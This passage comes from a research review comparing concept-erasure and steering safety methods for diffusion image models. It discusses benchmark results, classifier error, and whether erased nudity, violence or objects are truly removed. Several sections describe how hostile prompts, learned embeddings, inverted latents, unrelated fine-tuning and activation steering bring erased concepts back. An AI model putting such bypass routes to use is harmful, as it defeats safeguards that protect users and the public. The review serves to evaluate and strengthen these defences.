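| ESD-x | 42.2 | 39.8 | 16.6 |
| SPM | 7.9 | 18.7 | 10.0 |
| UCE | 64.6 | 65.4 | 5.1 |
| ESD-u | 64.0 | 17.9 | 2.0 |
| MACE | 64.9 | 64.3 | −14.7 |

Apart from SPM, which removed little of anything, every method that changes the weights did worst on horror. Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because nudity and violence consist of visible things such as body parts and blood, while horror often comes from mood and symbolism. MACE increased the number of horror pictures by about 15%. Part of the reason may be that it needs to outline the concept in its training pictures, which can't be done for a mood. The judge may also contribute, because it tends to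 flag pictures with unclear faces as disturbing, so pictures could be counted as horror because a method spoiled the faces.

SalUn, an erasure method, matched the steering method SLD-Max on nudity and came close on violence, but only with enough training pictures. It removed 25% of nudity with 20 pictures, 81% with 200 and 97% with 1,000. The number of pictures made almost no difference to how much nudity concept ablation or MACE removed.

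ESD-x did better than ESD-u on violence and horror, whereas ESD-u came out ahead in every category in Huang and colleagues' table. The earlier version of the study suggests that ESD-u suits tangible targets and ESD-x suits atmosphere, which fits the violence and horror figures here but not Huang and colleagues' results.

### Hostile prompts

To see how the methods cope with deliberate attacks, Chen and colleagues took 501 prompts from Ring-A-Bell and generated ten pictures for each. They used the single-theme models, with 200 training pictures where a method needs them. These are the erasure proportions in percent:

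| Method | Nudity | Violence | Horror | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 93.9 | 100.0 | 90.5 | 96.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 92.1 | 99.7 | 83.6 | 94.0 |
| MACE | 91.9 | 91.7 | 59.5 | 85.0 |
| SLD-Strong | 51.5 | 89.4 | 69.2 | 73.6 |
| SalUn | 73.7 | 54.2 | 34.0 | 55.9 |
| UCE | 49.5 | 48.5 | 33.2 | 45.6 |
| Negative prompt | 6.0 | 51.0 | 36.7 | 34.3 |
| SLD-Medium | 3.0 | 52.0 | 28.3 | 32.0 |
| ESD-u | 44.3 | 14.9 | 17.0 | 24.4 |
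| Concept ablation | 4.0 | 39.0 | 10.1 | 22.2 |
| ESD-x | 10.9 | 18.4 | 11.1 | 14.6 |
| Li and colleagues' vector | 9.6 | 12.4 | 8.7 | 10.8 |
| SPM | 1.3 | 7.1 | 9.3 | 5.8 |

The negative prompt removed 83% of nudity on I2P but only 6% here. This fits the guidance collapse that Jain and colleagues observed on Ring-A-Bell prompts. SLD-Medium also lost almost all its effect on nudity.

Chen and colleagues write that AdvUnlearn is the most robust method and credit its adversarial training, but SLD-Max scores slightly better on all three themes in their table. AdvUnlearn has the advantage when users can edit the code, because they can remove SLD.

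MACE came third here, which is surprising because it ranked eighth on I2P. The researchers argue that MACE depends less on the wording of a prompt because it learns from unsafe pictures where the concept appears. This is plausible for nudity and violence, but it doesn't explain why MACE did so much worse on ordinary horror prompts. The differences between the two sets of prompts may matter as much as the method.

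### The cost to ordinary pictures

A method that erases nudity should not also remove harmless body parts. To measure this, Chen and colleagues used NudeNet to count exposed body parts, then subtracted the proportion of harmless parts erased (feet, armpits and bellies) from the proportion of sexual parts erased (breasts, buttocks and genitalia). A high score means that the method erased a much larger proportion of the sexual parts than of the harmless ones.

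No method scored highly. SLD-Medium had the largest gap, at 12 percentage points, followed by ESD-x and AdvUnlearn at about ten. SLD-Max had a gap of four points, and ESD-u had none. SalUn scored −6 because it removed a larger share of the harmless parts than of the sexual ones. The researchers think it learned to associate the whole human body with nudity. However, the measure penalizes strong methods, because a method that removed every exposed body part would score zero, the same as one that removed nothing.

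The next table sets the erasure proportion on I2P beside the quality of pictures from 10,000 COCO captions.

| Method | Erasure proportion on I2P | FID (lower is better) | CLIP score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLD-Max | 91.8% | 33.43 | 23.75 |
| SLD-Strong | 81.5% | 27.72 | 24.66 |
| Negative prompt | 73.6% | 26.32 | 25.05 |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.5% | 22.24 | 23.20 |
| SalUn | 62.2% | 24.70 | 24.64 |
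| SLD-Medium | 60.0% | 24.02 | 25.47 |
| Li and colleagues' vector | 57.7% | 30.01 | 24.59 |
| MACE | 33.1% | 51.24 | 16.39 |
| Concept ablation | 27.5% | 19.26 | 26.02 |
| UCE | 23.3% | 33.67 | 23.58 |
| ESD-x | 10.1% | 18.64 | 25.11 |
| SPM | 6.6% | 19.40 | 26.29 |
| ESD-u | 6.4% | 17.77 | 24.70 |

SLD shows the trade-off most clearly because its settings differ only in strength. Moving from Medium to Max raises the erasure proportion by 32 points but worsens both quality measures. *SHIFT* (2026), which steers the newer model Flux, reports the same pattern.

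The trade-off between removal and image quality is less consistent across methods. UCE removed a quarter as much as SLD-Max and did slightly worse on both quality measures, so a developer with this target would gain nothing by choosing it over SLD-Max. AdvUnlearn has a good FID but the second-lowest CLIP score, so its images look realistic but follow their captions less well. ESD-u has the best FID, mostly because it changed little.

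MACE's poor image quality seems to come from erasing the themes together. When it erased only nudity, its FID was about 21 and its CLIP score about 24. Using more training images can also reduce quality. Increasing the number from 20 to 1,000 worsened SalUn's FID from 17.9 to 23.7 for nudity and from 18.9 to 46.6 for horror.

The table's quality figures match those in the earlier version, whose word list also covered hateful and political content, so they may come from slightly different models than the erasure proportions do.

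### Six-CD

*Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that most I2P prompts produce an unsafe picture only occasionally, so many of the pictures in a test on them would have been safe anyway. The researchers collected 6,326 prompts for harmful content and 4,518 for nudity from I2P and three other sources, then kept those for which at least four of five pictures were unsafe. This left 991 prompts for harm and 1,539 for nudity. The smaller sets produced nearly the same ranking of methods as the full ones, with correlations of about 0.98.

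The study compares ten methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using Q16 to detect harmful content and NudeNet to detect nudity. Three methods are new to this report: SDD retrains the model, EMCID edits some of its layers with a closed-form calculation, and SEGA is a steering method. Ren and colleagues used the developers' settings where these existed and otherwise tuned the methods themselves. The table shows the percentage of pictures that the classifiers flagged, with margins of error of about two percentage points or less.

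| Method | Harm | Nudity |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 76.8 | 81.0 |
| MACE | 27.1 | 3.7 |
| SDD | 20.2 | 3.8 |
| UCE | 53.6 | 10.5 |
| ESD | 50.7 | 12.0 |
| Negative prompt | 45.5 | 20.8 |
| SLD | 31.4 | 41.7 |
| SEGA | 16.9 | 53.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 72.4 | 79.9 |
| SPM | 76.9 | 80.3 |
| EMCID | 76.9 | 80.6 |

(Another table in the paper claims to list the percentage removed, but its figures are evidently the percentage that remained. It would otherwise make Forget-Me-Not one of the best methods.)

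On nudity, these results reverse the order that Chen and colleagues found. Four methods that change the weights beat all three steering methods. ESD's 12% corresponds to an erasure proportion of 85%, almost exactly the figure its developers reported. This is good evidence that ESD works on nudity when nudity is the only target and the settings are suitable. On harm, ESD and UCE removed only about a third of the flagged pictures, while SEGA removed 78%. Ren and colleagues suggest that a few target words can't cover the almost unlimited range of words for harm.

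Steering can fail when there are many concepts to remove. In a test on Stable Diffusion 1.5, the researchers tried to remove 100 copyrighted characters at once. A classifier still detected them in 81% of pictures with a negative prompt and 75% with SLD, but in fewer than 1% with UCE. This is probably because both steering methods put every name into one text, which becomes too long for the text encoder. The problem didn't arise in the comparison by Chen and colleagues because their fourteen words fit easily.

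*Six-CD* also measures whether a model keeps the rest of a prompt when it removes the unwanted concept, which COCO captions can't test. If a user asks for Mickey Mouse eating a burger and the model must not draw Mickey Mouse, the picture should still contain the burger. *Six-CD* uses prompts in two versions, with and without the unwanted concept. It generates pictures from the first version and computes their CLIP score against the second. When 15 people compared 50 pairs of pictures, they agreed with this score 87% of the time.

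Every method had a lower score on nudity prompts than on entirely harmless ones, and MACE had the largest drop. SDD, which was run on another version of Stable Diffusion, scored 0.26 on nudity prompts and 0.32 on harmless ones. Removal doesn't explain the whole gap, because EMCID removed practically no nudity and its score still fell from 0.33 on harmless prompts to 0.29 on nudity prompts.

### EMMA

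*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025; published at CVPR 2026) tests whether erasure removes a concept or only the link to its name. It covers 206 concepts, from dogs to company logos, including the seven I2P categories. The prompts for each concept use its name, the name with a prefix, synonyms, and short and long descriptions that avoid the name. ChatGPT wrote the synonyms and descriptions, and the image model generated 30 pictures per prompt.

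Wei and colleagues erased the categories one at a time and reported the percentage of images without the erased concept, according to NudeNet, Q16 and an object detector. The table shows 100% minus each score, which is the percentage of images that still contained the concept. All the methods here ran on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Method | Name | Prefix | Synonyms | Short description | Long description |
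|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 52.9 | 45.4 | 43.3 | 24.7 | 39.4 |
| ESD | 19.5 | 15.9 | 19.5 | 17.0 | 29.3 |
| MACE | 18.6 | 24.7 | 31.7 | 20.9 | 34.5 |
| UCE | 37.6 | 41.5 | 41.8 | 21.8 | 33.3 |
| Concept ablation | 40.5 | 30.6 | 31.7 | 22.1 | 34.0 |

When the prompt named the category, ESD and MACE removed nearly two-thirds of the inappropriate images. When the prompt was a long description, ESD removed only a quarter and MACE an eighth. The fifth method, Forget-Me-Not, ran on Stable Diffusion 2.1 and lowered the rate of inappropriate images for named categories only from 33.8% to 33.3%.

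ESD is the best of these methods on every type of prompt except the bare name, where MACE leads by one point. That contradicts its last place in Chen and colleagues' table and supports the view that the 14-word target largely caused that ranking. The result for long descriptions is evidence against that view. I2P prompts are often indirect too, so some of ESD's weakness on them would probably remain with a shorter target.

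Some of the descriptions may be too vague to call for a picture of the intended content, such as harassment. Four English speakers matched the short descriptions of inappropriate content to the right category 79% of the time, and the long ones 89% of the time.

*EMMA* also tests safe concepts that resemble the erased one, such as intimacy for the sexual category. The original model drew these correctly in 63% of pictures, compared with 48% after ESD and 62% after UCE. ESD's stronger erasure therefore also impairs safe concepts close to the target, but it has little effect on unrelated objects (95% before and 92% after).

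Wei and colleagues conclude that most methods preserve picture quality, which seems to conflict with the trade-off above. But they compute FID by comparing COCO photographs with pictures generated from the test prompts, including prompts for the erased concept. Replacing a gory scene with an ordinary one brings the picture closer to COCO even if its quality is no better. ESD's improvement in FID from 77.0 to 69.7 is therefore no evidence that erasure preserves picture quality.

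### What a shared test can settle

Comparing the three studies shows how the same method performs under different protocols. The table gives erasure proportions in percent, calculated from the published rates for *Six-CD* and *EMMA*.

| Method | Chen and colleagues, all themes | Chen and colleagues, nudity | *Six-CD*, harm | *Six-CD*, nudity | *EMMA*, name | *EMMA*, long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
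| ESD | 6 | 64 | 34 | 85 | 63 | 26 |
| UCE | 23 | 65 | 30 | 87 | 29 | 15 |
| MACE | 33 | 65 | 65 | 95 | 65 | 12 |
| Negative prompt | 74 | 83 | 41 | 74 | – | – |

Each column uses the same prompts and the same judge for every method, so a large difference reflects the methods and their settings. Developers' tests rarely allow that comparison, because a team may reuse its rivals' reported figures or tune its own method more carefully. A shared test also reveals weaknesses that a developer might not look for, such as a negative prompt's failure against hostile prompts or MACE's effect on horror.

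ESD's score ranges from 6% to 85% across columns. A common protocol tests every method the same way, but it has to choose one target, one set of prompts and one judge, and a different choice can change which method scores best. *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024) tests 33 concepts from six perspectives and likewise found no method that was best on all six. *eval-unlearn* (2026) tries to make such choices visible with a public leaderboard that records every method's full settings.

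Using one shared configuration puts methods that need tuning at a disadvantage, but tuning each method separately reintroduces the researchers' judgement. Chen and colleagues give no error bars, so small differences between closely ranked methods may be due to chance. None of the three comparisons includes Receler, CASteer, SAeUron or ShieldCLIP, and the evidence on these four still comes mainly from their own developers or from developers of competing methods.

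The largest gap is in results for individual types of harm. Chen and colleagues cover only nudity, violence and horror, and *Six-CD* puts everything except nudity into one group. *EMMA* includes all seven I2P categories but averages them in its main results. Hate would be difficult to add, because the earlier version found hateful content in only 0.15% of the original model's I2P pictures, or about seven of 4,703. That is too few to measure how well any method removes it.

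## How much of the remaining rate is classifier error

Most of the residual rates so far count pictures that a classifier flagged. The classifier can mistakenly flag an acceptable picture (a false positive) or miss an inappropriate one (a false negative). A strong removal method leaves few inappropriate pictures, so false positives can make up much of the remaining rate.

Schramowski and colleagues found that Q16 and NudeNet still flagged 9% of the I2P pictures at SLD's Max setting. They put Q16's false-positive rate at roughly the same level and assume that most of the flagged pictures are false alarms. (The paper calls these errors "false negatives", but the argument only makes sense for false positives.) If they are right, Max removed nearly all the inappropriate content, and 9% is about the lowest rate these classifiers could produce for such pictures.

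### Correcting an observed rate

The correction needs two numbers. The sensitivity s is the share of inappropriate pictures that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate f is the share of acceptable pictures that it flags. If the true rate is r, the classifier will report

observed rate = s · r + f · (1 − r)

Solving for r gives

true rate = (observed rate − f) / (s − f)

CASteer with clipping left an observed rate of 25.58%. With a false-positive rate of 9% and a sensitivity of 90%, the true rate is

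(0.2558 − 0.09) / (0.90 − 0.09) = 0.205

or about 20%. With one picture per I2P prompt, the classifiers would have flagged 1,203 pictures. On these assumptions, 866 of them were inappropriate and 337 were false alarms, so error accounts for 28% of the flags. The classifiers would also have missed 96 inappropriate pictures.

The 90% sensitivity is an assumption, and the estimated true rate depends heavily on it. The table shows the true rate for other sensitivities, with the observed rate held at 25.58%.

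| False-positive rate | Sensitivity 90% | Sensitivity 70% | Sensitivity 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 34% | 48% |
| 9% | 20% | 27% | 40% |
| 15% | 14% | 19% | 30% |

In more than half of these cases, the true rate is higher than the observed one, because the classifiers miss more pictures than they wrongly flag.

The proportional reduction is easier to correct because the sensitivity cancels out if both error rates stay the same before and after steering. The corrected reduction is then the fall in the observed rate divided by the difference between the original observed rate and the false positive rate, f. For CASteer, that is (48.9 − 25.58) / (48.9 − 9), or 58%, compared with 48% without the correction. False positives therefore make a removal method look less effective than it is, as long as the error rates don't change.

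But the error rates probably do change. As long as a classifier flags inappropriate pictures more often than acceptable ones, the observed rate can't be lower than the false-positive rate. With SLD's Max setting, the observed rate was 6% for both sexual and illegal-activity prompts, so the false-positive rate for those pictures was at most 6%. With ShieldCLIP, the retrained text encoder, Q16 and NudeNet flagged only 3.5% of the I2P pictures overall, which would be impossible if the false-positive rate were fixed at 9%.

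A classifier's false alarm rate also depends on the pictures it classifies. A method that turns a grim scene into a cheerful one should cause fewer false alarms than one that removes only the blood. The classifier's sensitivity can change too, because the harmful pictures that remain may be the subtle ones.

### What people found in the I2P pictures

Human labels are the best available reference, though they also depend on definitions. Chen and colleagues compared possible judges using their annotators' labels from all four prompt sets.

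Besides NudeNet, they tested three classifiers that cover all three themes. The question-answering model is asked whether a picture shows certain content, and flags the picture if the probability of "yes" is above 50%. CLIP compares the picture with four texts, one for each theme and one neutral, and assigns the label of the closest one. The Multi-Headed Safety Classifier (MHSC) adds a small trained network for each theme to CLIP's image encoder. The table gives their results for horror, with false-positive rates calculated from the other published scores.

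| Judge | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answering model | 89.3% | 94.8% | 13% |
| CLIP | 74.6% | 48.2% | 15% |
| MHSC | 73.6% | 16.0% | 3% |

MHSC produces few false positives, but it misses five out of six horror pictures. CLIP's sensitivity may be low partly because the set-up allows only one theme per picture, so a bloody horror scene may count only as violence. The scores imply that 29% of the labelled pictures showed horror. This matches the earlier version of the study, but the later version gives 21.5%, so the comparison may use older labels.

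Accuracy can be misleading when a harm is uncommon. CLIP's violence labels matched the annotators' on 90.7% of the pictures, but it detected only 35% of the violent ones. Only 11% of the pictures showed violence, so a classifier that never flagged it would have been 89% accurate. NudeNet was 81.8% accurate on nudity. The two versions of the study found nudity in 16% and 19% of the pictures, so a classifier that never flagged it would have been 84% or 81% accurate. NudeNet may still detect many of the nude pictures, but its accuracy alone isn't evidence that it does.

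The question-answering model, which Chen and colleagues used as the judge in their main results, came closest to the human annotators. The table shows its rates for the unmodified model's I2P images, inferred from the erasure proportions, next to the human labels.

| Theme | Annotators | Question-answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 15.5% | 21.0% |
| Violence | 10.1% | 7.4% |
| Horror | 20.7% | 34.4% |
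| Any of the three | 41.0% | 46.9% |

The overall rates are fairly close, but the model labeled two-thirds more pictures as horror than the annotators did and a quarter fewer as violence. Chen and colleagues attribute such disagreements partly to abstract and artistic pictures and partly to overlapping themes, since blood can count as violence or horror.

The horror figures also allow a test of the correction formula. The classifier flagged 34.4% of the images. Correcting for its 94.8% sensitivity and 13% false-positive rate gives 26%, which is closer to the annotators' 20.7% but still too high. The error rates are averages over four prompt sets, and the classifier seems to raise more false alarms on I2P than on the others.

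The formula gives a negative corrected rate when the original error rates are applied to I2P pictures that SLD-Max steered away from horror, because the classifier flagged only about 3.4% of them. The classifier's false-positive rate must have fallen from about 13% to 3.4% or less, probably because the steered pictures contained fewer of the dark scenes and distorted faces that had caused false alarms. This is the clearest evidence that error rates from unmodified pictures don't carry over to steered ones.

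### The same methods under a second judge

*Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation* (Jeon, Oh et al., 2025) scored the same methods with Q16 and NudeNet and then with MHSC, using 50 I2P prompts from each category except hate. The table gives the percentage of pictures flagged for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

| Category | No removal, Q16/NudeNet | No removal, MHSC | SLD-Max, Q16/NudeNet | SLD-Max, MHSC | ESD-u, Q16/NudeNet | ESD-u, MHSC |
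|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 43 | 11 | 16 | 6 | 22 | 8 |
| Violence | 43 | 27 | 15 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Self-harm | 48 | 21 | 10 | 10 | 24 | 12 |
| Sexual | 63 | 48 | 30 | 17 | 27 | 18 |
| Shocking | 60 | 26 | 26 | 17 | 29 | 17 |
| Illegal activity | 40 | 14 | 12 | 8 | 19 | 9 |
| Overall | 49 | 25 | 18 | 13 | 24 | 14 |

The original model's overall rate is half as high under MHSC, and its harassment rate is a quarter as high. Q16's false alarms could explain part of the difference, but so could MHSC's misses, because it missed a lot of horror in the comparison with human labels.

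MHSC is sometimes the stricter classifier, though. With SLD-Max, it flagged violence at a rate of 20%, compared with 15% for Q16 and NudeNet. SLD-Max therefore cut violence by only 26% as measured by MHSC, but by 65% as measured by Q16 and NudeNet. The choice of classifier also affects the comparison between methods. SLD-Max has a clear lead over ESD-u under Q16 and NudeNet but only a one-point lead under MHSC, which is too small to matter with 300 prompts.

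On the 30 template phrases, ESD-u hardly changed the rate of inappropriate images, which fell from 72% to 70% under Q16 and NudeNet and from 74% to 72% under MHSC. Because both measurements agree, classifier error is unlikely to explain ESD-u's failure on these phrases.

Jeon and colleagues added MHSC because they had used Q16's score to train their own method. Their method rewrites a prompt after a vision-language model has checked the resulting picture, up to three times. After three rounds, the rate of flagged pictures fell by 73% under Q16 and NudeNet but by 56% under MHSC. When they combined the method with SLD-Max, the rate fell from 18% to 10% under Q16 and NudeNet but from 13% to 12% under MHSC. Most of the apparent gain in the combined test may come from training on Q16's score.

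### Newer judges and ruined pictures

A vision-language model can tell a safe picture from a useless one. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Kil, Nam et al., 2026) used Qwen3-VL-8B to sort pictures into four groups: full violation, partial violation, safe and not relevant. "Not relevant" covers pictures that have degraded into noise and coherent ones that no longer relate to the category.

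Strong guidance can turn an image into noise, which NudeNet labels safe because it contains no body parts. NudeNet also makes the opposite mistake, flagging swimwear and sports clothes as nudity.

Kil and colleagues tested their own steering method, EBSG, which uses example words and pictures to decide when and where to intervene. They generated pictures from the 60 prompts in each I2P category that ranked highest on Q16, then scored each picture with both Q16 and Qwen3-VL. The table gives the percentage of pictures that Q16 flagged and the percentage that Qwen3-VL classified as full violations.

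| Category | No removal, Q16 | No removal, Qwen3-VL | EBSG, Q16 | EBSG, Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 63.3 | 73.3 | 10.0 | 16.7 |
| Harassment | 53.3 | 73.3 | 28.3 | 15.0 |
| Violence | 71.7 | 61.7 | 25.0 | 5.0 |
| Self-harm | 81.7 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 28.3 |
| Shocking | 86.7 | 85.0 | 11.7 | 3.3 |
| Illegal activity | 70.0 | 65.0 | 55.0 | 15.0 |

For illegal activity, Q16 and Qwen3-VL roughly agree on the original model but not on EBSG. Q16 flagged 55% of the pictures steered with EBSG, while Qwen3-VL found full violations in only 15%. If Qwen3-VL is right, most of these Q16 flags are false alarms or minor cases.

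The threshold for counting a picture as a violation can affect the residual rate as much as the choice of judge. For self-harm, Qwen3-VL found full violations in 28% of EBSG's pictures and partial violations in another 48%. The residual rate is therefore 28% or 77%, depending on whether partial violations count. Kil and colleagues' main score treats partial violations as successes.

That score also treats irrelevant pictures as failures, so it doesn't measure safety alone. When SLD-Max had to remove all seven categories at once, 70% of its self-harm pictures were irrelevant and only 7% were full violations. Someone worried about harm would call that a good result, but a user who wanted the picture they described might not.

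This scoring reversed a ranking on P4DN, a set of prompts optimized to get past safeguards against nudity. NudeNet flagged 6.0% of the pictures from two other steering methods, SAFREE and SGF, used together, and 9.3% of the pictures from EBSG. In repeated runs, Qwen3-VL rated 73% of the combination's pictures as successes, compared with 97% of EBSG's. Most of the combination's failures were probably irrelevant pictures, since NudeNet found little nudity in its output.

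Qwen3-VL also misclassifies some pictures. Twenty people sorted 400 pictures from the original model, SAFREE and EBSG into the same four groups. When safe and partial counted as one group, Qwen3-VL agreed with the majority on 82.6% of the 328 pictures that received at least three votes. Agreement scores for a single category could shift by around six points by chance, because there were only about 40 pictures for each set of instructions.

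In a second test, the model was shown 672 pairs of pictures and asked which picture in each pair was safer. It rated more than half of the pairs as ties and was right on 94.7% of the rest. GPT-4o rated nearly two-thirds as ties and made no mistakes on the rest. These models seem reliable when one picture is clearly worse, but less useful for small differences.

### Nudity after erasure

The most direct human evidence on pictures from modified models is for nudity. For *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026), five students labelled pictures from ten methods as nude or not. Each method produced 2,000 pictures, from 100 prompts with 20 random seeds each. The students' labels supported the detectors' results, including which methods did best. Classifier error therefore doesn't seem to explain the study's main finding, although the exact rates could still be off.

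The rates also depend on NudeNet's confidence threshold. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but misses more nudity. Jain and colleagues used a threshold of 0.45 for most of their Stable Diffusion 1.4 tests and 0.6 for the newer FLUX model, to match earlier papers. Kil and colleagues chose 0.8 because lower thresholds produced too many false alarms.

The list of body parts that count as nudity also varies. *Beyond Text Prompts* includes a bare male chest, as do three of Jain and colleagues' four benchmarks. Their test on Ring-A-Bell doesn't, and it also used an older version of NudeNet. Jain and colleagues kept the settings the same within each table, so their comparisons between methods are still fair, but a false-positive rate measured at one setting can't be used to correct a result obtained at another.

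### Harms that the classifiers miss

NudeNet can't detect hate, so a hateful picture without nudity counts only if Q16 flags it. Q16 judges the picture without its context, but hateful meaning often depends on context. A drawing of a person may be harmless on its own but insulting next to a caption or as part of a known meme. Chen and colleagues left hate and extremism out of their later study because these themes often have no distinctive look and different people judge them differently.

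Accuracy can also make a poor classifier look good when the harm is rare. In the earlier version, MHSC had the highest accuracy on hateful content, but Chen and colleagues attribute this to its low sensitivity. Only 2% of the images across the four prompt sets were hateful, so a classifier that never flagged hate would have been 98% accurate.

If Q16 misses much of the hateful content, correcting for its errors raises the remaining rate instead of lowering it. With CASteer and clipping, the observed rate for hate prompts was 29%. Assuming a false-positive rate of 9%, the true rate would be 25% if Q16 detects 90% of hateful images, but 49% if it detects only half.

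Even the correction formula assumes that people agree on what is hateful, because no one can measure a classifier's error rates without an agreed definition. Chen and colleagues' annotators found hate in about seven of the 4,703 I2P pictures, whereas Qwen3-VL found full violations in 44 of the 60 pictures from Kil and colleagues' hate prompts. Those 60 prompts were an extreme selection, and the pictures were not the same, but ordinary classifier error is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The definitions probably differ, since Chen and colleagues' only keywords for hate were "nazi" and "terrorism", which would leave out most insults and caricatures.

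## Whether the concept is removed or only suppressed

Even with a perfect classifier, a low residual rate could mean either that the model has lost the ability to draw the concept or that it has only stopped responding to the usual words for it. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) calls the first "destruction" and the second "avoidance".

If a method has destroyed a concept, no input or further training on unrelated pictures should bring it back. The model should also draw much the same substitute each time, because the prompt still guides it towards the concept and it produces the nearest thing it can draw. If a method only makes the model avoid the concept, other inputs should revive it, and the substitutes should vary more because the prompt no longer guides the model towards anything in particular. Destroying a concept should also harm similar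 concepts more than avoiding it does.

### Seven methods under several tests

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues used seven methods to erase ten kinds of object and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Gradient ascent trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept. Task Vector first trains the model to generate the concept better, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO trains the model against prompts that bypass the erasure.

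Besides ordinary and hostile prompts, the researchers tried learned embeddings, which act like invented words for something in a set of example pictures. They also ran the first 10 of 50 steps with the original model and the rest with the erased model. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. The last column gives the recognition rate for unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

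| Method | Ordinary prompt | Hostile prompt | Learned embedding | Unfinished picture | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

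All seven methods look successful on ordinary prompts. The other tests suggest that UCE and both versions of ESD mostly avoid the concept rather than remove it. When UCE finished pictures that the original model had started, the concept was recognizable in 62% of them, compared with 78% when the original model finished them, although the original model's first steps had already supplied part of the concept.

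Gradient ascent comes closest to destroying the concept, but it also had the lowest recognition rate for unrelated concepts, so some of its resistance may come from general damage to the model. Overall, the study found that thorough erasure tends to harm other concepts, and that a method can pass one test and fail another. STEREO, for example, resisted hostile prompts better than it resisted unfinished pictures.

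The substitutes also fitted the predictions. Gradient ascent and Task Vector often produced one consistent substitute, while ESD's varied more. The researchers acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce consistent substitutes too. They did not test abstract concepts such as violence.

### M-ErasureBench and its repair

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested ESD, UCE and Receler on ten everyday categories, such as airplanes and cats, using text prompts, learned embeddings and inverted latents. An inverted latent is starting noise that corresponds to an existing picture, and image-editing software often uses it. For learned embeddings and inverted latents, the study compared users who have the erased model's weights with users who don't. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a detector found the erased object. The inverted-latent rows used an empty prompt,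 which was usually the hardest case.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text prompt | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
| Hostile text prompt | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Learned embedding, without the weights | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Learned embedding, with the weights | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Inverted latent, without the weights | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Inverted latent, with the weights | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

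The original model drew the object in 96.1% of the pictures from ordinary prompts, so all three methods strongly suppressed it on those prompts. Receler's adversarial training also protected it from hostile prompts, but not from inverted latents, which brought the object back almost every time when the user had the model's weights. Weng and colleagues conclude that these methods disrupt the link between text and picture without fully erasing the concept.

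Their repair, IRECE, works while the model generates a picture. At one step, it uses the cross-attention maps for the concept's name to find where the object is forming. It marks that region with a mask M and replaces the latent there with fresh noise ξ:

z_new = (1 − M) ⊙ z + M ⊙ ξ

The erased model then continues from z_new. With inverted latents and access to the weights, IRECE lowered the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE and from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler. The paper's abstract reports reductions of "up to 40%", but the smallest of these is 40.5 percentage points. Airplanes and birds almost disappeared from the images, while other content replaced cats and dogs.

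IRECE is a form of steering, so it leaves the model's ability to draw the object in place.

Inverting a picture that shows the concept produces starting noise that carries information about that picture. If a model can recover the picture from this noise after erasure, that doesn't prove by itself that the concept is still in the model and was only suppressed.

### Concepts that return after unrelated training

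Further training on unrelated pictures avoids this problem because those pictures don't show the erased concept. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from models and then fine-tuned them on four pictures of a dog, as a user might do to get portraits of a pet. The rate at which the model erased with ESD produced guns from ordinary prompts rose from 2% to 24% after one common kind of fine-tuning, and to 6% and 10% after two other kinds.

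A model can't learn what a gun looks like from dog pictures, so ESD must have left much of the ability to draw guns in the weights. The size of the effect is less certain because most of the rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests only about 50 pictures per test, and because one of the two hostile-prompt tests gave a lower rate after the fine-tuning.

The researchers' own method, SHACE, erases a concept while leaving unchanged the 30 attention heads (parallel units of an attention layer) that change least in ordinary fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, the rate rose from 0% to 6% with SHACE and from 0% to 34% when the same method protected no heads. Protecting 30 random heads worked equally well on ordinary prompts, with a final rate of 4%. The choice of heads mattered on a hostile-prompt test, where the rate after fine-tuning was 16% with the chosen heads and 42% with random ones.

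In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) found that concepts erased with ESD and UCE came back in high quality after light training meant to revive them. This is weaker evidence of avoidance, since training aimed at a concept may partly teach it again, but it is still a practical problem for anyone releasing a model. Li, Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor other weight-editing methods can guarantee that a concept won't return when someone deliberately retrains the model on it.

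### Evidence from inside the model

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, looked for suppressed concepts in the activations. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond to a concept in the original model but respond less after erasure. They then added the corresponding direction to the erased model's activations to steer it back towards the concept, leaving the prompts and weights unchanged. As a control, they added random directions built from other features.

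The study covered 67 combinations of an erasure method and a concept. It counted a concept as recovered if the chosen direction brought it back in at least 20 percentage points more pictures than a random direction did, and a statistical test confirmed the difference. Concepts were recovered in 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but in only 14 of the 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted characters or logos. The chosen direction brought nudity back in 48% to 77% of pictures, depending on the erasure method, compared with at most 6% for random directions.

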